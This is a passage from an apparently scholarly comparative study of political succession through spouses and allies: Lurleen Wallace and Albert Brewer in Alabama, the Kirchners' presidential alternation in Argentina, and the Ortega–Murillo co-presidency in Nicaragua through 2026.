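Lurleen Wallace died on 7 May 1968, aged 41, after 16 months in office. The state constitution gave the governorship to the lieutenant governor, Albert Brewer, so George could no longer rely on his wife's loyalty. Brewer took the oath the same day in George's presence.

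Brewer seemed an excellent replacement from George's point of view, and he had a reputation as a "Wallace man". As Speaker he had led the house that passed the succession amendment in 1965, and in 1966 he had won the lieutenant governorship by more than four to one with the help of Wallace's allies. Earlier in 1968 he had travelled to northern states with other Alabama lawyers to help get George onto the presidential ballot. However, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Albert P. Brewer (1968-71)*, he had kept some independence even as Speaker.

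Brewer kept most of Wallace's people, replacing only a few aides. But he left unfilled many of the cabinet jobs that governors had long given to political operatives, and halved the personal use of state cars. He also issued the first code of ethics for state employees. In 1969 he persuaded the legislature to pass a large package of school reforms, with an immediate pay rise of 12.9% for teachers. According to AlabamaWX's *On This Day In Alabama History*, he sought no input from George Wallace.

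Brewer differed from the Wallaces on race more in style than in policy. The National Governors Association's *Albert Preston Brewer* notes that he did nothing to alter the state's commitment to states' rights, and he too resisted federal court orders on integration. He was less confrontational, however, and more black Alabamians held public office by the end of his term. A patron who cared only about keeping the segregation policy might have found him tolerable, but George had lost the power to make decisions and hand out jobs.

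The loss did not end his presidential campaign. Much of the early organising was already done, including the drive in California, where his party needed 66,000 registered members and signed up 100,000. George stopped campaigning for five weeks after his wife's death and then resumed. In September he polled at 20 to 25% nationally. In November he carried five southern states and won 46 electoral votes, too few to send the election to the House of Representatives, where he had hoped to bargain with the other candidates. The governorship evidently helped him launch the campaign, but by mid-1968 he could manage without it.

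### The 1970 election

In 1970, George wanted to be governor again as a base for another presidential run. The 1968 amendment now worked against him because it allowed Brewer, the sitting governor, to run for a full term. The old rule would probably have kept Brewer off the ballot.

Brewer and George met in late 1969. According to the Alabama Political Reporter (2014), Brewer said afterward that George had given his word that he was not interested in running, though only the two of them could know what was said. The Encyclopedia of Alabama also records that George pledged to support Brewer, but its entry on Brewer says only that Brewer believed George would stay out of the race. Brewer announced his candidacy in 1969, and George entered shortly before the filing deadline.

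If George made the promise, Brewer did not betray him by running again, because George had told him to go ahead. Brewer refused to withdraw when George changed his mind, but by then he had committed himself to the race and had a record of his own to defend.

Brewer told voters that Alabama needed a full-time governor, a reference to George's constant travelling. He built a coalition of black voters and better-off or educated white voters, and unexpectedly led the first round of the Democratic primary.

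| Candidate | First round | Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Brewer | 428,146 (42.0%) | 525,951 (48.4%) |
| George Wallace | 416,443 (40.8%) | 559,832 (51.6%) |
| Five others | 175,191 (17.2%) | – |

Between the two rounds, George gained about 143,000 votes and Brewer about 98,000. George's side ran a viciously racist campaign, spread false rumours about Brewer's family and circulated doctored photographs of him with black activists. George won the runoff by just under 34,000 votes, so about 17,000 voters switching sides would have elected Brewer. The Republicans ran no candidate in the general election, which George won easily.

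President Richard Nixon's campaign organisation secretly gave Brewer's operatives more than $400,000, because Nixon wanted to deprive George of a base for the 1972 presidential election. The payments are some of the best evidence of what the governorship was worth to a presidential candidate, since a rival spent that much to keep George out of office.

George returned to office in January 1971. In 1974 he used the amendment from Lurleen's term to become the first Alabama governor to win a second consecutive term. When he had to leave again in January 1979, he put up no stand-in, sat out one term and won the 1982 election. That supports the *Advertiser*'s view in 1965 that he could safely wait.

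### Wife and ally in the same seat

Lurleen and Brewer each served part of the same four-year term after their patron, George Wallace, so comparing them can look like a test of choosing a wife versus an ally as successor.

| | Lurleen Wallace | Albert Brewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time in office | 16 months | 33 months |
| Route to office | Ran openly in George's place | Succeeded from the lieutenant governorship |
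| Who made the main decisions | Mostly George | Brewer |
| School segregation | Resisted federal guidelines | Resisted court orders, less aggressively |
| Own projects | Mental hospitals and parks | School reform and an ethics code |
| George's attempt to return | Died before it | Ran against him |

The theory predicts this difference in control. Lurleen, who had helped George's career for more than twenty years, let him govern, but Brewer, an ally with a career of his own, did not. Brewer was less likely to meet the condition for handing back an office because he had a smaller share in George's gains and, at 39, more to hope for from keeping the job.

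But Lurleen and Brewer differed in other ways too. Lurleen had promised voters that George would make the decisions, and she owed her victory to his name. Brewer had made no such promise and had won his own statewide election by a bigger margin, even if Wallace's allies helped. He became governor only because Lurleen died in office. If George had picked Brewer in 1966, announced that he would make the decisions himself and taken the office across the hall, Brewer might have been more compliant, at least for a while.

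The comparison also cannot show that a wife is more likely to give the office back, because Lurleen died before she had to choose. Under the amendment she could have run again in 1970. She had disliked public life and would probably have stepped aside, but Flowers remembered her growing to enjoy the 1966 campaign, and her popularity rose while she was governor. If she had run again, George might have faced a second term for her instead of one for Brewer.

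One wife and one ally are too few to show how much difference marriage usually makes, but Brewer's case shows that an ally's record as a supporter is a poor guide to how he will behave as governor. Brewer had been useful to George while George or Lurleen held the office, and he stopped taking direction soon after he became governor himself.

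## Argentina, 2003–2015: the Kirchners' plan to alternate

Cristina Fernández de Kirchner succeeded her husband, Néstor Kirchner, as president of Argentina in December 2007. Unlike Lurleen Wallace, who had never held office before she ran in her husband's place, Cristina had been a legislator for most of the previous eighteen years. The law also allowed Néstor another term, which George Wallace could not have. Many observers concluded that the couple planned to alternate so that neither would ever reach the term limit.

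### The rule and the arithmetic

Article 90 of the *Constitución de la Nación Argentina* (Argentina.gob.ar) gives the president and vice-president four-year terms and allows them one consecutive re-election. They must then sit out a full term before running for either office again. Swapping offices with each other counts as re-election. Cristina was a senator, so Néstor's presidency did not count against her.

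On his own, Néstor Kirchner could have served from 2003 to 2011 and returned in 2015. With the help of his wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, he could fill the four-year gap in two ways.

| Term | Néstor alone | Two terms each | One term each | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | Néstor | Néstor | Néstor | Néstor |
| 2007–2011 | Néstor | Néstor | Cristina | Cristina |
| 2011–2015 | Someone else | Cristina | Néstor | Cristina |
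| 2015–2019 | Néstor | Cristina | Cristina | Mauricio Macri |

Alternating after single terms meant that both Kirchners would be eligible at every election, so they could put up whichever of them had the better chance. If they had alternated after two terms each, only Cristina could have run in 2011, and Néstor would have spent his second term with everyone knowing he had to leave. Single terms did not give the couple any more years in office, since either rotation could continue for as long as they won elections.

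Alternating after single terms also required more trust, because Néstor could return in 2011 only if Cristina gave up the second term the constitution allowed her.

### Why Néstor stepped aside

In an embassy cable reposted in Posteamelo's *Cablegates de Embajada Argentina 2*, US diplomats discounted talk that Néstor would make way for his wife in 2007, because they thought he was too intent on keeping power. They expected him to face the term limit in 2011 and then either amend the constitution or hand over to her. Néstor himself had left the choice open, telling audiences from June 2005 that the next candidate would be a male or a female penguin, according to Montero and Vincent's *Del “peronismo impuro” al “kirchnerismo puro”* (2013). The couple were nicknamed penguins because their political base was in the far south.

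On 1 July 2007, the cabinet chief, Alberto Fernández, announced that Cristina would run. MercoPress' *Argentinian president to swap jobs with wife* (2007) reported that the Kirchners had not publicly explained the decision. Polls suggested that either of them would win easily, but Néstor by more. Fernández, who had an obvious interest in giving a high figure, put Néstor's support at nearly 60% of voters. Nobody seems to have doubted that Néstor could win.

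Fernández's own explanation, according to DPA's *El 19 de julio lanzarán candidatura presidencial de esposa de Kirchner*, was that Néstor thought it a good time for renewal and that Cristina was the best person to take the government's changes further. Néstor would work on building a broader political movement. This made some sense, because the government's candidates had just lost the mayoralty of Buenos Aires and several governorships, and 61% of voters had a positive image of Cristina, against 52% for Néstor. A new candidate might win back the urban middle class.

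Cristina won the October 2007 election with 45% of the vote, 22 points ahead of her nearest rival, but lost in the largest cities. Bonvecchi and Giraudy (2008), in *Argentina*, judged that her voters were more uniformly poor than those of any other president elected since 1983. The couple had hoped to add progressive middle-class voters to the traditional base of Peronism, the movement founded by Juan Perón, but ended up depending on that base.

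Members of Néstor's inner circle said instead that he wanted to avoid becoming a lame duck, a leader whose allies drift away because he cannot run again, according to an article on Project Syndicate. The article added that Cristina might feel the same way after four years and pass the office back. The lame-duck explanation is hard to separate from a plan to alternate, since stepping down early preserves a leader's influence only if people expect him to return or to keep running things from outside.

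Critics quoted by Caistor-Arendar (2007), in *Cristina Kirchner's moment*, also thought the couple wanted to get round the two-term limit by swapping the presidency every four years. Braun and Ardanaz (2008), in *Kirchners swap keys to Argentina's executive suite*, noted that many pundits expected Néstor to succeed his wife in 2011. These observers inferred this from the term limit and from his decision to leave while he was ahead. None of them claimed to have heard of a plan from either Kirchner.

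Amending the constitution would have been the more direct route, but an attempt to loosen re-election limits in the province of Misiones had failed in 2006. Bonvecchi and Giraudy list that failure among the setbacks that cost the government middle-class support.

### What the couple said later

According to Notife's *Cristina Fernández presenta su libro*, Cristina wrote in her 2019 memoir, *Sinceramente*, that Néstor had proposed running for a second term himself, after which she would run in 2011. She wrote that she refused outright, telling him that if she ran after his two terms, people would say he was putting up his wife because he could not be re-elected.

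If this is accurate, the Kirchners were planning at least two elections ahead, and Néstor's original idea was the one in the table's "two terms each" column. Cristina wanted to go first, at least partly because the early swap would look less like evasion. The passage does not show whether she had agreed to step aside for him in 2011. She was still an active politician when she wrote it, with good reason to present the decision as hers, and Néstor was no longer alive to dispute her account.

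Néstor's own words are better evidence that he meant to return. In El Cronista's interview *En este país las muertes definen el estado de la opinión pública*, the journalist Ceferino Reato said that Néstor told politicians and pollsters at the presidential residence in October 2010 that he would be the next president "unless I die first". He died two weeks later. Alberto Fernández, who had by then left the government, had also predicted to US diplomats that Néstor would run.

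A statement made in 2010 can't prove what the couple had agreed in 2007. By then they had also suffered their first election defeat, in the 2009 midterms, with Néstor leading the campaign. La Nación's *Cristina Kirchner y su recorrido por el laberinto del poder* describes the choice of candidate for 2011 as still unresolved when he died. Néstor therefore probably left office in 2007 hoping to return, and almost certainly wanted to by the time he died. The idea that Cristina would return in 2015 and the two would keep alternating is a guess by outsiders, but a reasonable one, because the rule allowed it and the couple had a motive.

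### Was Cristina a stand-in?

Cristina sat in the provincial legislature of Santa Cruz from 1989 and in the national Congress from 1997, first as a deputy and then as a senator. In 2005 she won a Senate seat for the province of Buenos Aires, the largest in the country. Liliana De Riz, in Real Instituto Elcano's *Argentina Ushers in Matrimonial Presidency*, writes that she opposed an economic emergency law in 2002 and abstained each time Congress extended it, even while her husband was president and using its powers. Fernández, who was promoting her candidacy at the time, said that she had been decisive in every major decision of Néstor's government. MercoPress also described her as one of Néstor's main advisers.

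Her candidacy still depended on her husband, who chose her without a primary, although Szusterman (2007) notes in *Argentina's new president* that none of the other thirteen candidates went through one either. Cristina spent much of the campaign abroad, refused to debate and, according to Szusterman, relied on the presidential plane and state funds. Néstor had won her the support of provincial governors from several parties. Supporters at her inauguration told Caistor-Arendar that she had won because he was popular and that they wanted his policies to continue.

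Cristina encouraged them to expect that. Shortly before taking office, she said that for her and for all Argentines Néstor "will continue to be President". She kept most of his ministers, with a new economy minister as the main exception. At her inauguration, however, she said she would take charge of the presidency herself. The Kirchners never made a promise as clear as that of George Wallace, who had told Alabama's voters that he would make the decisions.

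Néstor had no government post after 2007, but in 2008 he became leader of the Justicialist Party, the main Peronist party. US diplomats thought the job would help him keep "his wife's critics and rivals at bay", according to a cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Reato described him as the centre of the couple's politics, economic policy and business dealings, and said everyone knew he was the boss, Cristina most of all. Montero and Vincent call him the country's dominant political leader at the time of his death.

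Such judgements may be biased. Dora Barrancos, who headed gender studies at the University of Buenos Aires, told Caistor-Arendar that Argentine machismo was compatible with having a woman in power, particularly if people believed a man was in control behind the scenes. Observers who expected to find Néstor in charge may have looked less hard for Cristina's own decisions.

Reato concludes that Néstor and Cristina both took a hard line in the 2008 conflict over farm taxes and that neither wanted to give way. The dispute began under Néstor. Farmers held their first strike against his government in 2006, and in November 2007, a month before he left office, it raised the taxes on exports of soya, wheat, maize and sunflower. Cristina's government tried to raise export taxes again in 2008, and the protests grew into the first major crisis of her presidency.

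So the crisis cannot show which of them was in charge, because Cristina would have acted the same way whether she was following Néstor's orders or agreed with him. Lurleen Wallace's support for segregation presents the same difficulty, but Lurleen had no political record from before or during her marriage to suggest what she might have done alone. Cristina had a long record, which suggests that she shared most of Néstor's aims.

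Néstor Kirchner probably expected his wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, to hold the presidency until he could return, and in that sense she was a stand-in. The evidence does not show that she was his proxy. The Kirchners seem more like partners, with Néstor as the senior one, and much of his influence after 2007 came from a party and alliances that he had built himself.

### The vice-president's vote

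Néstor had reason to be wary of allies, since he had won the presidency in 2003 with President Eduardo Duhalde's backing and then defeated him for control of Peronism. Even so, the couple needed an ally in 2007 to broaden their vote, and they chose Julio Cobos, the governor of Mendoza, as Cristina's running mate. Cobos belonged to the Radical Civic Union, the Peronists' historic rival, and led a group of Radicals who had sided with Néstor.

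Accounts differ on who picked Cobos. Braun and Ardanaz wrote that Cristina chose him. La Nación's *¡Qué vicepresidente me pusiste, Néstor!* reported that Néstor later told an audience that some mornings she would say to him, "What a vice-president you gave me, Néstor!" His version is probably closer to the truth because, although he was joking, he was taking the blame for a bad choice, and he had been building the alliance with Cobos's Radicals since 2006.

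Cristina had reason to complain. During the farm protests, the government sent the tax increase to Congress as a bill. The Senate tied, and Cobos, who presided over it as vice-president, cast the deciding vote against his own government. The measure then lapsed, as an editor's note in *Mi aparente fragilidad* records.

The Kirchners could do little to punish Cobos, because a president can dismiss ministers but not an elected vice-president. He would have become president if Cristina had died in office, as Lurleen Wallace did, and he took charge whenever she travelled abroad. Néstor accused him of deliberately obstructing her government, according to a US cable published in Página/12's *Los cables utilizados* (2011). According to another cable, republished by Scoop, Cristina's second cabinet chief, Sergio Massa, told American diplomats that the Kirchners' political machine was concentrating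 on "pummeling" Cobos and Macri, whom he saw as potential candidates for 2011.

Vice-President Cobos had little share in the Kirchners' success and not much to fear from them, and he could hope for more by breaking with them. Néstor had also weakened whatever loyalty there was. De Riz reports that Néstor backed a rival ticket in the 2007 elections in Mendoza, Cobos's home province, and that its victory cost Cobos his local power base. Cobos then needed a new source of support, and the farm vote gave him a national following.

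Comparing Cristina's loyalty with Cobos's disloyalty is no fairer than comparing Lurleen Wallace with Albert Brewer. Cobos never agreed to hold an office for Néstor, and the bill he defeated was Cristina's own, so her support for it did not test her loyalty to her husband. Other allies left too. Reato says that the conflict drove away moderate Peronists from the farming regions, many of whom had belonged to Néstor's party for years. The episode does show the risk of choosing a running mate for the votes he brings, since the vice president is next in line for the presidency and can break a tie in the Senate.

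### Néstor's death

Néstor died of cardiac arrest on 27 October 2010, when Cristina had just over a year of her first term left. After months of keeping her intentions to herself, she ran again in 2011 and won with 54% of the vote, nine points more than in 2007.

Reato attributes the result to Néstor's funeral. The polling firm Poliarquía found that Cristina's positive image rose by 20 points after it. Sympathy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the election came a year later. But she clearly remained popular after Néstor could no longer campaign for her.

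The theory predicts that a stand-in will keep the office once the patron dies. Cristina did, but this is not strong support for the theory, because she had nobody to hand the presidency back to, and a loyal widow who wanted to continue Néstor's work would also have run. His death also removed the only real test of alternation: whether she would have given up a lawful second term in 2011 for a husband who had told people he wanted the job.

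Cristina's next actions are better evidence of how much influence Néstor had had. Reato describes a change in how the government worked. Néstor had kept decisions to himself but was willing to bargain, and he spent hours with the mayors and provincial bosses who ran Peronism locally. Cristina used to tell him that receiving the mayors was a waste of time. After his death, she delegated more and relied on La Cámpora, a youth organisation whose members were enthusiastic, loyal and seldom critical, and which gained more power than it had had under him.

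Cristina also had to learn how parts of the system worked. Reato says that Néstor had set up a network of private business dealings, later the subject of a corruption investigation, and that she knew of it but not the details. Rafael Bielsa, a former foreign minister, said that Néstor kept some matters from her because he needed a candidate who was not involved in them. If Reato is right, the president knew less than her husband did, although a patron who has left office might be expected to worry about how much he no longer knows, and reorganising things took several months after his death.

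La Nación's *Alberto Fernández* reported that, on the second anniversary of Néstor's death, Fernández said Cristina had thrown overboard everything her husband had done. He had fallen out with her, so he is not a neutral witness. Reato, who is more careful, thinks Cristina was the better candidate and Néstor the better manager, but notes that Néstor's economic model depended on high commodity prices and might have failed under either of them. The change in her methods and circle of advisers is therefore better evidence of Néstor's earlier influence than the decline in the government's results. It suggests that he had managed the party and its alliances, but not that he had been forcing policies on her.

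### The limit in 2015

Cristina's 2011 win gave her a second consecutive term, so the constitution barred her from running again until 2019. Néstor, who had left office in 2007, could have run in 2015 if he had still been alive.

Some of Cristina's supporters wanted to amend the constitution so that she could stay in office, and one member of Congress, Diana Conti, spoke of wanting an "eternal Cristina". This required a convention, which Congress could call only by a two-thirds vote. The midterm elections of October 2013 ended serious talk of a third term. Cristina's coalition won about a third of the national vote and remained the largest force in Congress, but it fell far short of two-thirds. In the province of Buenos Aires, its candidates lost to a list headed by Massa, her former cabinet chief.

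A legal commentary published by CRT Educazione (2025) praises Cristina as the only elected Argentine leader who never promoted a constitutional reform. She did not formally propose one, but that is weak evidence that she accepted the term limit on principle. After 2013 a proposal would certainly have failed, and before then she could let her supporters test the idea.

The Kirchners had expected to choose which of them would run in 2011. In 2015, the government's candidate was Daniel Scioli, who had been Néstor's vice-president. Cristina had never trusted him, and had once publicly accused him, while he was chairing the Senate, of organising a press campaign against her. She now had to campaign for him, and he lost narrowly to Macri.

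The plan to alternate single terms depended on both partners being alive, so the early swap also turned out to be a disadvantage when Néstor died in October 2010. If the couple had followed his original proposal and he had still died then, his vice-president would have served out the last year of the term, and Cristina could have run in 2011 and again in 2015. By taking her turn in 2007, she kept the presidency in the family through that last year but reached her term limit four years sooner.

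In 2019, Cristina was free to run for president again, but she asked Alberto Fernández to head the ticket and ran for vice-president herself. She acknowledged that they had had their differences, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Alberto Fernández*. He denied that he would be her puppet. They won the election. This time Article 90 covered the partnership, so if they had swapped offices at the next election, both would then have had to sit out a term.

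## Nicaragua: from first lady to co-president

Nicaragua's Supreme Court set aside the presidential term limit for Daniel Ortega in 2009, and the National Assembly deleted it from the constitution in 2014. Ortega could therefore already run as often as he liked when his wife, Rosario Murillo, first held elected office as his vice-president in January 2017, and he did not need her to get round a term limit.

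Murillo's offices have instead put her next in line. Ortega turned 81 in November 2026, and people expect him to leave office through illness or death, since he no longer faces term limits. He has never left the presidency to her, so the case cannot show whether a spouse would hand an office back. It better shows what happens to a patron's control when he shares power with a relative for many years and then weakens.

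### The term limit and the ban on relatives

Before 2014, Article 147 of the constitution barred a sitting president from the next election and barred anyone who had served two terms from running again, according to Constitute Project's *Nicaragua 1987 (rev. 2005)*. Ortega had been president from 1985 to 1990 and again from 2007, so both rules applied to him in 2011. The two-term limit was for life, so even a loyal stand-in could not have returned the office to him later.

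On an ordinary reading of the same article, his wife could not have run either. The article barred the sitting president's close relatives from running for president or vice-president. It covered blood relatives to the fourth degree, which includes first cousins, and relatives by marriage to the second degree.

Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua's *Ley de Reforma Parcial a la Constitución Política* (2014), approved on 29 January, removed both limits on a president's own terms. It also removed the minimum vote share needed to win, which had been 40%, or 35% with a five-point lead. But the amended text in Constitute Project's *Nicaragua 1987 (rev. 2014)* keeps the ban on relatives.

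Murillo still ran for vice-president in 2016. It is unclear on what grounds the electoral authorities accepted her, but the ban's wording can arguably be read to allow her candidacy. In Panama, where the constitution has a similar ban, Panamá América's *La constitucionalidad de la candidatura de la primera dama* defended a first lady's candidacy by arguing that a spouse is not legally a relative by marriage. In this technical sense, a wife is a relative by marriage of her husband's family but not of her husband. On this reading, Nicaragua's ban would apply to the president's sister-in-law but not to his wife. Anyone drafting a rule against family succession is unlikely to have wanted that result.

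Murillo was still married to Ortega when she ran, and nobody stopped her. In Guatemala, the courts kept Sandra Torres off the ballot in 2011 even though she had divorced the president. A ban on relatives works only if judges or election officials are willing to apply it to the president's family.

### Murillo's rise

Murillo, a poet from Nicaragua's elite, ran communications for Ortega's unsuccessful 2001 presidential campaign and married him in 2005 after many years as his partner. When he returned to the presidency in January 2007, she became the government's only spokesperson and, in practice, the head of its cabinet.

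These dates come from *Nicaragua*, an account of the couple's inner circle that Havana Times published in January 2026, with reporting by Confidencial, a Nicaraguan outlet that works from exile. According to Confidencial, Ortega concentrated before 2017 on the army, foreign allies, big business and the opposition. Murillo ran the machinery of government and organised the ruling party, the Sandinista National Liberation Front, including its youth wing and the town governments it controlled. She had therefore spent ten years running much of the state before she stood for election, while Lurleen Wallace became governor with no experience of government.

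Ortega named Murillo as his running mate in August 2016. Salinas (2016) pointed out that this put her in the constitutional line of succession, because a vice-president takes over from an absent president. The vice-presidency was also an elected post, so Ortega could not dismiss her, just as the Kirchners could not dismiss Julio Cobos. He may have thought this a small risk with a partner of several decades.

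### What the co-presidency added

In 2021, Ortega began calling Murillo his "co-president", a title that did not exist in law until the constitution of 2025. Murillo had run for vice-president in 2021, and the constitutional change promoted her partway through the term without an election.

The same text made the other branches of the state "organs" that the presidency coordinates and gave the presidency more direct command of the army and police, according to ABC Color's *Ortega y Murillo construyen "una dinastía con pies de barro" en Nicaragua* (2026). It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, including the term the couple were already serving.

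At least one of these powers belongs to the couple jointly. Article 126 allowed "the Presidency" to appoint vice-presidents and decide their duties, but did not specify which co-president's choice would prevail if they disagreed.

Infobae's *El politólogo Manuel Orozco advierte que la muerte de Daniel Ortega* (2026) explains that under Article 124, if one co-president leaves office for good, the other completes the term. This made little difference to what happens if Ortega dies, because under the 2014 text the vice-president already took over for the rest of the term. Murillo would therefore have become president if Ortega had died at any time since January 2017.

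The co-presidency matters more if Ortega is alive but unable to govern. Under the old rules, two-thirds of the National Assembly had to declare a president incapacitated before the vice-president could take over on those grounds. Murillo now has presidential powers of her own, so she can govern without such a declaration. The party's deputies would probably have voted as the couple wished, but a vote would have made it clear to the whole country how ill Ortega was.

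Juan Sebastián Chamorro, an opposition politician who sought the presidency and spent 611 days in prison, argues in NTN24's *Rosario Murillo no es querida ni siquiera por los seguidores del Frente* that Murillo created the co-presidency to avoid any transition that needed the National Assembly's approval. He is right that a transition caused by the president's illness would have needed it, but he is mostly wrong about death. As vice-president, Murillo would have succeeded without a vote, although the Assembly would then have elected her new deputy.

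| | 2014 constitution | 2025 constitution | 2026 amendments, if they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential term | Five years | Six years | Seven years |
| Head of state | One president | Two co-presidents | Two co-presidents |
| If a president dies | The vice-president takes over | The other co-president completes the term | As in 2025 |
| Deputies | One elected vice-president | Vice-presidents chosen by the presidency | "Presidential designates" chosen by the presidency |

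### The amendments of 2026

On 19 July 2026, Ortega said that Nicaragua would hold no more elections. He said the aim was to keep the opposition from "seizing the government" again (Selser and Oré, 2026, *Ortega's frail return to public revives succession debate in Nicaragua*).

A month later, Murillo announced that the National Assembly would take up a constitutional amendment, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno de Nicaragua avanza en las reformas* (2026). The Assembly passed it on 1 September in the first of two votes. The amendment would bar anyone the authorities class as a "traitor to the homeland" from elected office, and lengthen the terms of elected officials and the heads of the army and police to seven years. Infobae's *Nicaragua profundizó en 2026 la concentración estatal de poder y el deterioro* (2026) gives 18 January 2027 as the date of the second vote, without which the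 amendment cannot take effect. Infobae describes the change as an increase from five years to seven, omitting the 2025 extension to six.

*¿Qué cambia en Nicaragua con la nueva reforma constitucional* (Benavides, 2026) reports that the next election will be in 2028 if the amendment passes. Under the five-year term in force when the couple last ran, a new president would have taken office on 10 January 2027, so the couple would have added two years to their own term while serving it.

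An election in 2028 seems to contradict Ortega's promise that there will be none. He may have meant that there would be no more elections the opposition could win, and excluding "traitors" would almost guarantee that. On 2 October, the Organization of American States passed a resolution, with 32 votes in favour, calling on Nicaragua to repeal the couple's recent reforms.

On 22 October, the Assembly held the first vote on a separate amendment, which would replace the vice-presidents in Article 126 with "presidential designates". The presidency would appoint the designates and decide their duties. The couple had left the vice-presidency empty for more than 20 months. EFE's *Nicaragua elimina la figura de vicepresidente y crea la de "designados presidenciales"* (2026) reported the amendment along with opposition complaints of a "dynastic succession". The second vote on this amendment is also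 due in January 2027.

The change from vice-presidents to designates may be mostly in name, since the 2025 text already let the presidency choose its deputies. The more important change came in 2025, when deputies stopped being elected. Albert Brewer and Julio Cobos could defy the people who had helped them into office partly because they had been elected themselves. A designate would not have that protection. In the wording quoted by Infobae, the new sentence omits the old promise of immunity from prosecution.

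### Ortega's absences

Ortega made 11 public appearances between January and October 2026, down from an average of 26 in the same months of 2018 to 2025, according to a count by Confidencial cited in El Espectador's *Murillo ya prepara la sucesión de Ortega en Nicaraguga* (2026). The Hudson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, counted eight by the October vote in its own report. The two counts may use different definitions or end dates, but both are less than half his earlier average.

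Ortega was not seen in public from 2 September to 9 November, his longest absence since 2007. The vote on presidential designates took place during this period. He reappeared at a ceremony for Carlos Fonseca, who founded the Sandinista Front. He walked slowly on Murillo's arm and spoke a few words into a bunch of flowers as if it were a microphone. Infobae's *Entre rumores sobre su salud, Ortega se acerca a dos décadas* (2026) describes relatives standing close by in case he fell.

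The television pictures show that Ortega is frail, but not what is wrong with him or how much he understands. Selser and Oré of Reuters could not verify the rumours about his health, and the government did not answer their questions. The following week, police reportedly arrested several of his medical staff, including his Cuban cardiologist. El Espectador's *El régimen de Nicaragua arresta a personal médico por filtraciones* attributes the order to Murillo and says she was looking for the source of leaks about his condition. That report relies on independent and exiled journalists, one of them a former political prisoner.

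### Who makes the decisions

Confidencial describes years of disputes between Ortega and Murillo, some bad enough to paralyse the government. The disputes usually ended in a compromise that became policy. In this account, the couple made decisions together until 2021. Since then, and especially since early 2025, Murillo has made them alone and told Ortega only what she chooses. She has taken over his old responsibilities, including the army and foreign policy, and has forbidden officials to contact him directly.

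Murillo has also removed people who were close to Ortega. Two of the most prominent in recent years are Néstor Moncada Lau, his national security adviser, and Bayardo Arce, an economic adviser and one of the party's historic leaders. When the couple filled the Supreme Court, Murillo reportedly chose eight judges, while Ortega managed to keep only one, the former chief justice Alba Luz Ramos, whom Murillo had ordered out of the court in October 2023. If that is accurate, it is the clearest sign of a disagreement between them.

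Almost all of this comes from exile media and opponents of the government. They have contacts inside the party, but they have also suffered under the couple and have reason to emphasise any split. They also disagree on when Ortega lost control. Artículo 66, another critical outlet cited by Infobae, says Murillo has governed without his direct involvement since 2024, while Confidencial says the couple stopped making decisions jointly in 2021.

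Pro-government sources confirm less. In her address of 17 November 2026, which a friendly radio station published as *Intervención Compañera Rosario Murillo, 17 de noviembre*, Murillo announced a new deputy foreign minister, along with new houses, road repairs and the carrot harvest. She attributed the appointment to the "Pueblo Presidente" ("People as President"), one of the government's names for itself. The speech shows that she speaks for the government on matters large and small, as she has since 2007, but not who chose the deputy minister.

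Murillo probably now makes most of the government's decisions. Ortega is rarely seen and looks ill, yet the government has continued to pass major constitutional changes during his absences. Somebody must be directing it, and no other figure has a position comparable to hers. However, outsiders cannot be sure that Ortega has no say at all.

### Whether their interests are still aligned

Ortega evidently wanted his wife, Murillo, to succeed him. He chose her as his running mate in 2016 and called her co-president in 2021, when by most accounts he could still have refused. So she was not necessarily working against her ailing husband by taking over from him. He may also have accepted that his old comrades would try to stop her, in which case removing them would have been part of his plan too.

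Daniel Ortega and Rosario Murillo have strong reasons to stay together. They have children who work in the government and stand to inherit whatever the couple keep. Both would also be in danger if they lost power, because a new government would be unlikely to investigate only one member of the family. In 2019 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on their son Laureano, calling him a key facilitator of corruption in his parents' government.

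A less friendly reading is that Ortega agreed to let Murillo succeed him after his death, but she has replaced him while he is still alive. The main evidence is the ban on direct contact with him. It would stop his friends from telling him what she was doing and stop him from asking them for help, though a loyal wife might also limit visitors to protect a sick man or hide his condition from rivals. The ban also leaves outsiders with almost no way of finding out what he wants, so they can't tell whether she is carrying out his wishes.

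The theory predicted that a patron with a party or a large personal following would keep more control than one who relied on marriage alone. Ortega had both, but he seems to have lost control because a following protects a patron only while he is well enough to direct it. His followers stayed loyal, but he became too weak to give them orders, and his wife was the person best placed to give orders in his name.

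### Two relatives who broke with the couple

Humberto Ortega, Daniel's brother, commanded the army until 1995. In 2024 he publicly questioned whether the people around Daniel could hold on to power after Daniel's death. The police put Humberto under house arrest, and he died that September.

Confidencial lists Humberto among the once untouchable rivals whom Murillo removed. She had a motive, since he had cast doubt on her succession. But Daniel was still president, and he either approved of his brother's treatment or failed to prevent it. Knowing which would help show how much power he had left. The episode fits the prediction that brothers break away more often than spouses, but it is only one case, and Humberto was not holding an office for Daniel that he could have refused to give back.

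Zoilamérica Narváez, Murillo's daughter from an earlier relationship, accused Ortega in 1998 of sexually abusing her. He denied it, and Murillo publicly took his side. Ortega was then leader of the opposition, and his career could have ended if Murillo had supported the accusation.

The Centro de Estudios Transdisciplinarios de Centroamérica (Cetcam), a research centre that studies Nicaragua from Costa Rica, considers this choice Murillo's first step to power. Infobae's *Falta de legitimidad de Rosario Murillo amenaza su control del poder* (2026) summarises Cetcam's argument that she built her influence in the party and the state from then on. It is plausible that Ortega felt indebted to her, but her later influence does not establish why she made the choice. She may have been ambitious, refused to believe her daughter, or feared losing her partner and her household.

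The accusation forced Murillo to choose between her partner and her child. Whatever her reasons, she chose Ortega, and their alliance survived. A couple's shared heirs are one reason to expect a spouse to be loyal, but Narváez was Murillo's child and not Ortega's, so family ties also gave Murillo a reason to side against him. Narváez has had no part in the family's government, while most of the couple's children have posts in it.

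### Who now stands in for whom

Ortega and Murillo share the presidency. Murillo appears to make the decisions, while Ortega brings the support of Sandinistas who have been loyal to him since the revolution. In Alabama, by contrast, only Lurleen Wallace held the office, and her husband both made the decisions and attracted the votes.

Rafael Solís, a former Supreme Court judge, says that Murillo needs Ortega alive because, even with his falls and memory lapses, he remains the person to whom many in the party feel loyal. Cetcam similarly calls the result of the reforms a "dynasty with feet of clay", saying they have given Murillo every legal power but no legitimacy among Sandinistas or the public.

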